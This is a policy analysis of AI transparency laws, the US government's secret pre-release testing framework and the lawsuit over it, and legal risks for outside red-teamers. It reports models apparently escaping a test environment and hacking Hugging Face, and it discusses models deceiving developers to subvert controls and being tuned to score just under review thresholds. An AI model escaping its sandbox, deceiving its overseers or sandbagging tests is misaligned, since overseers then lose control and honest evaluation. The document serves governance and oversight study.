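Suppose a large developer lets staff run a model without safeguards only on an isolated network and with a second person's approval. Whether anyone outside the company gets to read this rule depends on the law and on where the company writes it down.

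| Law | Published? | Filed or shown to an outsider? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only if the developer puts the rule itself in its framework | Possibly, in a confidential internal-use summary |
| RAISE Act | More likely, because the framework must go into detail | Possibly, in a confidential summary that other agencies may also see |
| SB 315 | Only if the developer puts the rule itself in its framework, or if the audit report mentions it | Possibly, in a confidential summary; the auditor can read the rule if the audit requires it |
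| EU act and Code | Unlikely, since a summary is enough | The AI Office sees it if it is in the framework of a company that signed the Code |

California's SB 53 requires the framework to cover the subject of the rule if the company made the rule to manage a catastrophic risk. The company could publish the rule in full, or black out a few words and explain why. It could also write only that it "restricts access to higher-risk versions of its models and reviews sensitive uses", and leave the rule itself in the staff manual. All three options seem compatible with the law's text, which requires the developer to describe only how it "approaches" the subject.

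The general sentence hides more than the redaction does, because a redaction shows readers that something is missing and comes with a reason. The duty to explain applies only to documents that the developer publishes under the act, so the developer can keep a rule in the manual without marking or explaining its absence from the framework. If the company later dropped the second person's approval, it would have no framework text to amend and no change to announce.

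The Office of Emergency Services might still learn of the rule. If the company assessed the risk of staff misusing such models and judged that risk acceptable because of the rule, the summary might well mention it. But the summary could also say only that "access controls" were in place.

New York's wording is stricter because it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. An official could reasonably object that a sentence about restricting access isn't detailed, and the company would then have to say more or explain a redaction. But the act doesn't define "in detail", so what the phrase requires will be unclear until someone tests it. The official's office may also write regulations, and the act suggests that these could require developers to publish more or send their frameworks to the office. The office could use that power to ask for the operating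 rules on models without safeguards.

### The developer decides how much detail to give

SB 53 begins with a finding that some developers' reporting is inconsistent and insufficient, and that the state needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". But the act lets each developer define its own thresholds, choose its own safeguards and describe them at any length. It sets no template or minimum level of detail, so two companies could both comply with documents that nobody could usefully compare.

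There are good reasons to let companies write the detailed rules instead of fixing them in a statute. Models change faster than legislatures can act, so a legal requirement for isolated networks might be outdated or even harmful by the time it took effect. Companies also need some freedom to tighten a procedure overnight without first consulting their lawyers. But neither reason shows that companies should also decide how precisely to report their rules.

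The acts also give a cautious lawyer a reason to cut details from a draft framework, because a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty. If the company has published the rule on isolated networks and an engineer runs the model on a connected one for an afternoon, the breach is easy to prove. If the framework had promised only "appropriate controls", the state would have to show that the controls were inappropriate, with no agreed standard to measure them against.

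Keeping a rule unpublished can also weaken protection for employees who report breaches of it. SB 53 protects certain staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, and breaking a published rule is such a violation. If the rule is only in an internal manual, an employee who sees a colleague ignore it may instead need reasonable cause to believe that the breach points to a catastrophic danger, which is hard to establish from something like a missing signature.

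### False statements, audits and penalties

Each state forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. The ban gives even a vague framework some legal weight. A company that claimed to "strictly limit" access to models without safeguards, while hundreds of employees ran them on ordinary laptops, would risk violating it. But the ban does little about rules a company never mentions, because it applies to what the company says.

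The audit in Illinois could do more, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a significant step beyond the other two states. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large developer to hire an independent third party each year to check its compliance with the section on frameworks and reports. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the work. That could include the staff manual, since it is hard to judge whether a company follows its framework without reading its instructions to employees.

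The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied, any material deviations, and the strength of the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer publishes a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state. Officials who ask to see the report are entitled only to a redacted version. However, the act also exempts from disclosure any full version they obtain, so the drafters evidently thought this might sometimes happen.

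An auditor can catch a company that breaks the rule about isolated networks or publishes a rule it never put into practice. A vague framework is harder to address, because the audit measures compliance with the act, and the act doesn't require precision. The assessment of internal controls has to be "detailed", which gives a determined auditor some room to describe the actual rules. But the developer may restrict note-taking, require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and redact the result.

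The penalties are small for companies of this size. A "large" developer has annual revenue of more than $500 million, so California's maximum penalty of $1 million is at most about 0.2% of that revenue. The act doesn't explain how to count violations, so a rule broken every day for a year might count as one violation or 365. In all three states, only the attorney general may sue for the penalty. The main penalty clauses also apply only to large developers, so smaller ones have duties to publish and report but no matching fine.

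### Enforcement so far

New York's law hasn't taken effect, and the framework and audit duties in Illinois don't begin for more than a year. California has gone to court, but the most prominent case relies on older laws. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

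Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the act, called this a mistake. The act's definitions help explain the gap. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. An incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to subvert controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in that stole data and injured nobody could easily meet none of these conditions.

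OpenAI has since asked for a broader law. It had once opposed the act, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger protections against models that circumvent internal security controls. Both changes would bring testing more firmly within the act, but neither would by itself require a company to publish its testing rules.

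SB 53 expressly leaves duties under other laws in place, so the state could rely on them. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants the court to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI's spokesperson replied, in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified, and that the company had worked extensively and transparently to address it. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

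If the claim about misleading assurances succeeds, vague language will look riskier for companies than it does under SB 53 alone. Companies might choose a phrase like "constant oversight" because it commits them to nothing specific, but the state is now trying to hold OpenAI to it. Companies could respond by publishing rules precise enough to defend, or by no longer making assurances beyond the legal minimum, which the present statutes would allow.

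The dispute over evidence also bears on redaction. Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena in September, which the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the accusation is right, even a subpoena hasn't given the attorney general access to the redacted text, which makes the loss of New York's original right of access look more serious.

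### Where federal law could intervene

The state duties may not survive in their present form. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes California's and New York's laws as possible prime targets.

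SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. It also doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer, so a secrecy clause in a federal testing contract could override the duty to publish a rule if the company couldn't comply with both.

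## Why has the US government kept its framework for testing AI models secret?

In the summer of 2026 the US government finished its framework for testing AI models before release, and has refused to publish any part of it. When a non-profit sued, officials argued that disclosure would damage national security, reveal companies' confidential customer lists and expose legal advice and deliberations inside the White House. But in early August, before the lawsuit, a White House official had described the framework as unclassified and simply said that the administration wasn't going to broadcast it.

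### What the order made secret

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. An article on Mondaq, a site for legal commentary, calls the order a notable departure for an administration that had revoked the previous president's AI order on its first day in office. The article attributes the change to new models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, that could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves.

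The order directs agencies to create a benchmarking process and a framework for dealing with developers within 60 days, and it designates only the benchmarking process as classified. The *Complaint* (2026) filed by the non-profit Protect Democracy quotes the order's requirement for "a classified benchmarking process" to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered model. Under the "voluntary framework", a developer asks the government whether a model is covered and, if so, gives officials up to 30 days of exclusive access before release. The framework also provides for "trusted partners", organisations that get the model before the general public.

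According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the framework is also supposed to set requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure while the government has the model. That makes it mostly an operating procedure. The order classified the capability threshold and the tests behind it but did not direct officials to classify the procedure.

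| Part of the scheme | What the order provides | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking process | Classified | It measures advanced cyber abilities |
| Threshold for a covered model | Classified, but officials may share it with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered |
| Framework for review and early access | Voluntary, and not designated as classified | The 30-day limit, and what unnamed sources have told reporters |
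| Trusted partners | The framework provides for their selection | Neither the names nor the criteria |
| Clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Voluntary | A short press release |

The order also states that the framework is not a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). This matters to the legal dispute because the government has a better argument for secrecy if the framework is optional than if it is binding.

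### Who has seen the framework

According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office that coordinates cyber policy, reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits. These are three of the companies most likely to own a covered model.

On 3 August an unnamed White House official confirmed to Axios that the framework was complete but wouldn't describe it. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," the official said. The next day White House staff went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). A source told Fortune that only a handful of companies attended. Those present agreed to the arrangement. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework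 under wraps* (2026) cites three sources who said that only companies in the process would receive the details, which left out other developers, researchers and American allies.

The public knows about the framework's contents through people briefed on those meetings. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) collects their accounts. The framework reportedly covers closed-source models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, if they have advanced capabilities that could threaten national security. It excludes open models. It apparently doesn't clearly define either "advanced" or the threat. Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct a 30-day review of each covered model. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log access to it and restrict its own employees from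 using it.

If the account is right, the framework contains a strict rule on internal use. Developers write much of their code with their newest models, so a month without one could set back a company's work considerably. An employee who tried the model during the review might break a federal arrangement that only a small group at the company had read. Outsiders can't tell whether "restricted" means that no employees have access or that a few approved ones do.

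Because the definition is vague, a smaller company that wasn't invited has to guess whether to approach the government before releasing a strong closed model. Open-source developers have a different worry, according to Fortune, which is that customers may come to prefer closed models because the government has reviewed them.

### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

The Freedom of Information Act gives anyone a right to federal agency records unless one of nine exemptions applies. On 7 August, Protect Democracy used the act to request records from four agencies: the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) covers both the framework and GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse through which companies and agencies coordinate fixes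 for software vulnerabilities. For each, the group asked for the text or terms, the companies involved and the legal authority.

No agency had produced any records by 1 September, when the group sued. It alleges in the complaint that the executive branch now uses a "secret de facto regulatory regime" to decide which models companies may release, when and to whom. The group says it wants the procedure, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the criteria for access, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

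Much of the evidence that a voluntary scheme works like regulation comes from before the framework was finished. On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy, the bureau had never used export controls in this way before. At first Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 only to undisclosed trusted partners. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. Around the same time, the government asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming models to government-vetted partners, and OpenAI agreed without any public order.

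A developer that has watched a competitor lose its main products in ninety minutes has good reason to accept a voluntary review. But these events don't prove that the framework compels anyone to take part, since the bureau acted under a different power.

The group also fears favouritism. Its request cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the president takes a close interest in how much companies donate to his political interests. The group argues that nobody outside can rule out donations influencing reviews while the criteria are secret, though it doesn't claim that any has. A federal judge has since found that the administration treated one developer, Anthropic, unlawfully. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that on 27 August she struck down the Defense Department's designation of the company as a "supply-chain risk". She found that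 officials had wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising them, and wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check". Her ruling concerned military contracts, not model reviews, but it makes the worry about undisclosed criteria harder to dismiss.

Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists six people who filed declarations in support of the lawsuit, including Josh Becker, a California state senator, and Tom Chavez, a technology investor. Hendrix (2026), in *Declaration of Justin Hendrix in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, writes as editor of Tech Policy Press, a non-profit outlet that covers AI governance. Rothrock (2026), in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, writes as founder of Legion LegalTech, which builds AI software for litigators and had already sued the government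 in June.

The memorandum cites the declarations as evidence of three harms. State legislators had to vote on AI standards without seeing the federal ones. Investors and businesses were making irreversible commitments under rules they couldn't read. Independent evaluators were studying the same weaknesses as the government without knowing what it tested for.

Keeping the framework secret could harm a company that sells software built on a frontier model, because the company doesn't know whether a rival, as a trusted partner, will get the next version weeks earlier. But businesses often invest before they know what a government will do, so this harm alone may not persuade a judge that disclosure is urgent.

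After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI and two outside evaluators published detailed accounts within about six weeks. The evaluators' more specific complaint is that the people now working on fixes can't tell whether the federal review looks for the same failure, or whether their fixes conflict with federal requirements.

Protect Democracy asked for the records by 30 September, partly because a law protecting companies that share information through GOLD EAGLE was due to expire that day. The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a joint report to the court on 15 September, the group narrowed its request to the framework's text, GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation, the identities of the trusted partners and the legal authority for both programmes.

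### Thirty records, all withheld

The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and was withholding every page. It supplied a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and gives the legal grounds for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the entries.

| Record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
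|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a model | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Officials began clearing trusted partners on or before 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. During that period, they either used criteria that they later wrote into the framework or decided case by case. The 28 messages show that early access wasn't rare, though several of them may concern the same model.

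The only record the government offered on legal authority is a draft written nine days before the president signed the order. The index lists no later document that explains the legal basis for the framework or GOLD EAGLE, and no terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE. Companies may have joined without written terms, or the agencies may keep the terms somewhere they didn't search.

### Whether the exemptions fit

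An agency has to justify what it withholds. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in another case that judges decide afresh whether the agency has done so, read the exemptions narrowly and favour disclosure. But one valid exemption is enough to protect a passage, so Protect Democracy has to defeat every exemption claimed for the framework to get the whole text.

Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. In its letter, the government predicts "grave damage to national security". That phrase falls between the 2009 classification order's tests for Secret ("serious damage") and Top Secret ("exceptionally grave damage"), so it is unclear which level the government means.

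The events of August are a bigger problem for the explanation that the framework is classified. If it was classified on 4 August, the company staff who went through it that day should all have had clearances, and the official who told Axios it was unclassified would have been wrong. An agency may have classified it later. The 2009 order allows this even after someone has requested a document, but only one document at a time, and a senior official must personally take part in the decision or direct it. The framework may also repeat a few classified details, such as the threshold for a covered model. That would explain the official's remark reasonably well, but it wouldn't justify withholding all seven pages.

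Judges tend to defer to officials on national security. A Department of Justice guide to the exemption cites the president's responsibility, as commander in chief, for protecting national security. But agencies make mistakes when they withhold records. Perlin (2020) describes a lawsuit against the Defense Department in which, after seven years, a court-appointed expert examined a sample of withheld records. The department then released many of them, including the text of an Associated Press news report. Its index and sworn statements had not shown that the sample contained such material. A judge who relied only on the one-line entry for the AI framework could miss a similar mistake.

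Exemption 3 protects information that another statute requires agencies to keep secret. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share with the government, such as a report of an unrepaired flaw or a method of blocking an attack. Reports that companies send to GOLD EAGLE could easily qualify. Rules that officials wrote about access, logging and nondisclosure fit the act much less easily. The companies' edits to the draft came from outside the government, but comments on a policy aren't warnings about an attack. A list of customers doesn't obviously fit either.

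In intelligence cases, Exemptions 1 and 3 often either both apply or both fail. The Department of Justice's summary *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025) describes a case against the national intelligence director's office in which the court applied one test to both exemptions, whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. The court could use one test because the statute in that case protects intelligence sources and methods. The 2015 act's protection is narrower, so the government would have to show separately that it covers the framework.

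Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from others. The government claims it only for the 28 messages about trusted partners, arguing that the names come from confidential customer lists. This is probably its best argument. The Supreme Court held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A developer's customer list can plausibly meet that test. The argument fails for any partner that has publicly announced its early access. It also doesn't cover officials' reasons for accepting one customer and rejecting another, because the government didn't obtain those reasons from anyone else.

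Exemption 5 protects internal government documents that a court wouldn't make an agency hand over in ordinary litigation. The government invokes three privileges under it, which cover communications with the president, deliberation before a decision, and advice from lawyers. The draft order of 24 May fits the exemption well because it precedes the decision and includes a discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. Associated Press' *Trump administration invokes executive privilege* (2026) reported that the administration had also refused in November to release a legal memo on the president's acceptance of a jet from Qatar, and that an official called this "standard procedure". Privilege protects the advice, but the government could still state in a sentence which statute it relies on.

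Exemption 5 fits the finished framework less well. It covers only memos within or between agencies, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that a paper from an outside party arguing for its own interests doesn't count as one. The government wrote the framework, but the framework is harder to describe as internal advice because the government shared a draft with three companies and then presented the result to others.

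### Secret law and a voluntary framework

Courts have also held that an agency can't use Exemption 5 to hide its "working law", the rules and interpretations it applies. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court distinguished between advice given before a decision and documents that explain a decision already made. Officials need privacy to argue about what a rule should be. Once they have adopted it, the public has a strong interest in reading it and much less interest in who argued for what.

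The government could answer that the framework is voluntary. If a developer can decline the review without penalty, the framework looks more like an offer than a law. The government could add that the copy it found, dated a day before the deadline, is a draft. Protect Democracy can reply that officials called the framework finished, companies agreed to it, and agencies kept clearing partners for early access afterwards. Decisions about early access also affect people who never volunteered, such as a customer whose competitor gets a model first. The reply seems persuasive on early access, but it is weaker on the review itself unless there is evidence that developers can't really refuse.

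The privilege for presidential communications is a further obstacle to disclosure because it can protect final documents as well as drafts. A federal court in Washington rejected that privilege in 2013 for a presidential directive on foreign development aid. The White House had circulated the unclassified directive well beyond the president's close advisers, and agencies were following it. The AI framework has circulated even more widely, reaching private companies. Even so, winning this argument would remove only Exemption 5 as a ground for withholding the framework. The rule against secret working law wouldn't by itself require a court to release properly classified passages.

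### The duty to release separable parts

Even when an exemption applies, an agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. Protect Democracy cited this duty in its original request, along with a provision that generally lets an agency withhold information only if it expects disclosure to harm an interest the exemption protects. The government replied that none of the 60 pages contained anything it could separate and release.

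The framework's secrecy is surprising because the order already discloses that the review lasts up to 30 days, and repeating that limit could hardly endanger anyone. The framework presumably also contains nondisclosure terms and protections for companies' intellectual property, which resemble ordinary contract clauses. The 2009 order requires officials to mark which portions of a classified document are secret, so if they followed it, they have already done much of the work of separating the secret passages from the rest. They could release the 28 messages with the names of partners and models blacked out. The remaining text would show whether the partners had to accept any conditions.

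As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds. A judge can examine withheld records in private, and would need little time to read these seven pages. Congress could also ask for the framework. According to the Congressional Research Service (2020), agencies can't use the act's exemptions to withhold information from Congress, although the administration might still claim executive privilege.

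### Is the secrecy justified?

The law leaves agencies some choice, so secrecy can be judged on whether it is sensible as well as lawful. The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation must remain secret and that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

The argument for keeping the benchmarks secret is strong. A test of offensive cyber ability has to specify tasks, such as breaking into a particular kind of network, and a published list would show foreign governments which abilities American officials consider most useful or dangerous. Foreign developers could train models on those tasks, and an American developer could train a model to score just below the threshold and avoid the review. The NSA also collects foreign intelligence, so it has another reason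 to hide how well it understands a given method of attack. But Protect Democracy accepts that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, so these points don't justify refusing its request.

Security is another reason to keep the names of trusted partners secret. Each partner may have access to an unreleased model that is unusually good at hacking, and a thief could use the names to look for the partner with the weakest defences. That risk shrinks once the model is on general sale, so the government could publish the selection criteria immediately and the names later, unless a customer relationship was itself sensitive.

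A third possible defence is that there isn't much method to reveal. Participants in CSET's workshop agreed in 2024 that red-teaming had no settled best practices, and the framework reportedly leaves its main terms undefined. Officials may prefer to try a rough procedure on a few models before critics and lawyers examine it. This is a reasonable argument for calling the document provisional but a poor one for classifying it, because an unfinished procedure gives an enemy little to exploit and outside experts could help improve it.

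In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and 27 other organisations asked the president to release the framework. The signatories range from the free-market R Street Institute to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accept that there may be good reasons to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security, but insist that the government has an "unequivocal duty" to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also warn that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench them, and say that Congress needs to read it while it considers AI legislation.

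Their argument about competition is strong because the largest companies did more than read the draft. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google jointly edited it, a rival can't check whether they shaped the rules in their own favour. The letter's request is broad, however, since "operational details" might include how officials secure a model during review, and some of that could help a thief.

Fortune reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to rules that were both secret and voluntary. Secrecy weakens a voluntary framework because developers that haven't seen the rules can't choose to follow them. Fortune also said it was unclear whether the administration kept the framework secret for security reasons or because it didn't want input from outside researchers. The official's remark in August fits the second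 explanation at least as well as the first.

*Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, an Associated Press report carried by N+, describes critics' fears that the White House could alter or suppress test findings to please the technology industry. In it, Caroline Siegel Singh, director for AI at the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, says she hopes the government will staff the testing with nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who will serve the public. Publishing the framework wouldn't prevent interference with findings, but outsiders could at least see which officials had a say in them.

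### American and British testers

The US government used to publish more about its tests. In November 2024, its AI Safety Institute and the British institute of the same name published a joint report on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The report covered the model's biological, cyber and software development abilities and the strength of its safeguards, and described how the testers measured each. The US institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. The administration has since renamed it again to CAISSI, adding the word "superintelligence".

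CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, according to N+. In August, members of Congress began asking why its reports on the safety of AI systems had suddenly stopped. Two former officials said a White House office had recently asked the centre to report to it informally. The White House didn't answer specific questions about this. Some people think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

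CAISI may also publish little because its small team is busy with confidential reviews and has little time to write for the public, though that wouldn't explain withholding a framework that officials have already written. It has no permanent leader, after one director lasted days and the next a few months. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has lost staff.

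The British body, now called the AI Security Institute, has made some of its methods public. In 2024 it released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, as open source, so anyone can read the code and run a test the same way as the institute does. The release shows how the software works without revealing the tasks in a particular secret test.

Both countries have disclosed less about their agreements with developers. The American institute announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 in a press release that summarised their purpose. The British government published the text of a memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025, but it concerns broad cooperation rather than the conditions of a test. Neither document states who can stop a test or what happens when a model leaves its sandbox.

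The American framework could also affect British testing directly. According to the complaint, the order lets the US government have a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to "any other entity". Taken literally, that phrase includes the UK's AI Security Institute, so British testers might have to wait until the American review ended, unless the US government made the institute a trusted partner. Protect Democracy says the White House has refused to disclose whether any foreign government is on the list of trusted partners.

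## How do unclear rules affect the people who test models?

Outsiders can't read the federal framework, but even testers who can read a rule may be unable to tell whether it permits a particular test. What they do then depends largely on what would happen if they guessed wrong. If their company punishes mistakes, they avoid tests it might well have allowed, but if it rewards speed and nobody checks, they interpret the rule in whatever way lets them continue working.

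### Holding back and pressing on

Suppose an outside researcher wants to find out whether a public model would help someone break into a bank's network. The developer's terms forbid misuse but allow good-faith research. A finding would be worth 10 to her. If the developer judged her to be in breach, she would lose an account that she needs for all her other work, a loss of 100 on the same scale. The test is therefore worth doing only if the chance of losing the account is below 10%. At 2% her expected loss is 2, so she runs the test, but at 15% it is 15 and she drops it.

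The test is the same in both cases, and the developer may not object to it in either. Only the tester's guess has changed. Her calculation also leaves out everyone else. Finding a flaw might be worth 10 to her and 200 to the people who use the model, but they carry none of the risk.

An employee with a deadline makes a different calculation. He is required to run risky tests on a "suitably isolated" network. Using his existing network, which has a few outside connections, would save him a day's work, which he values at 10. He thinks there is a 50% chance that a reviewer would call this a breach, which would carry a penalty of 100. But reviewers look at only one test in fifty, so his chance of a penalty is 1% and the expected penalty is 1. Because this is less than the 10 he would gain, he decides that the network is isolated enough.

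Clearer wording alone wouldn't change that decision. If the rule plainly forbade his network, any reviewer would find a breach, but his expected penalty would rise only to 2. The company would have to check more than one test in ten to deter him. Many employees don't calculate like this. They want to follow the rules, and a clear rule would stop those who had misread a vague one.

A clear rule would help the researcher a great deal, and so would a smaller penalty. If the penalty for a mistake were 20 instead of 100, a 15% chance of making one would mean an expected penalty of only 3. A company that can't yet define exactly what is allowed can at least reduce the penalty for honest mistakes.

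### The safe harbour proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) seems to be the earliest systematic account of AI testers holding back. It compares the policies of seven developers and draws on the experiences of its 23 authors and their colleagues. It covers outsiders who test models that are already public, with or without the developer's consent.

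Six of the seven developers' terms prohibited much of this testing, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and attempts to produce things like hate speech or misinformation. To check whether a model refuses to write hate speech, a researcher generally has to ask for it. Cohere, the seventh developer, allowed deliberate attacks if the tester immediately reported any prohibited output.

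| Developer | Legal protection for testers | Explained how it enforces its terms? | Gave users some reason for enforcement? | Offered an appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and academic research on model safety | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | None | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Security research, with the company as sole judge of good faith | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Yes | Yes |
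| Meta | Security research, with the company as sole judge of good faith | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Permission for stress tests in its usage policy | No | No | No |

OpenAI added academic safety research after reading a draft of the paper, though the authors thought its scope was still ambiguous. They emailed the company to ask about research exemptions from its usage policy and received no reply.

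Enforcement didn't match the terms. Longpre and colleagues describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, but they also knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. A researcher who went by the terms would assume that a jailbreak was a breach, but might think the risk small after seeing what happened to colleagues. Many researchers waited for someone else to go first and then copied what that person had done.

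Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended accounts most often. It repeatedly blocked an artist who had shown that its model reproduced other people's images, and he lost hundreds of dollars in fees. The company also warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed copyright and this cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* describes several ways in which people who test models held back. Some chose milder attacks than the ones they thought important, for instance by testing text when images would have been more revealing. Others told only close contacts what they had found because they didn't know whether they could publish it. Some preferred Meta's Llama models because they could run them on their own machines without risking the loss of an account. In a talk about the paper, the lead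 author said that researchers may also worry about hurting their chances of getting a job at the companies they test.

These observations come from informal discussions, and the authors admit that their sample is skewed. They spoke to people who had chosen to do safety research and so missed anyone whom the terms had put off entirely, which probably makes the problem look smaller than it is. But they were also campaigning for a remedy and had reason to remember the bad cases.

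Under one proposal, developers would make two promises, one of which is a legal safe harbour. A developer wouldn't sue good-faith researchers under the American laws on computer fraud and on breaking copyright protections. It would also waive any terms that forbade the research, and would make the researcher's good faith known if somebody else sued. In return, researchers would test only the systems in scope, report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and stop if they found other people's data. The proposal's most important condition is that the company must not be the sole judge of good faith.

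A technical safe harbour would protect the researcher's account. She would register her project in advance, giving her affiliation, the prohibited topics she meant to test and a timeline. If the company's systems flagged her account, staff would compare her activity with her registration. If they suspended the account anyway, she could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who would decide within a set time, such as 30 days. A company could also let universities or non-profits approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse.

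In the researcher's calculation, both promises reduce the 100, and registration reduces the 15%. But registering a project doesn't give her permission to do it. The company would examine the form only after flagging her account, and could still suspend her if it had concerns.

One objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. The paper argues that protection would depend on what people did, which a court or reviewer could examine afterwards, and that it wouldn't cover crimes. This is convincing for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less so for account bans, because a company that sees someone extracting instructions for a weapon has to decide at once whether to cut them off. The paper calls for more evidence on these trade-offs.

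### What developers offer testers now

Progress since 2024 has been uneven. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside testers, but it relied on the same review of seven companies. More than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour. A later proposal, described in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, combines the two safe harbours with a standard form for reporting flaws.

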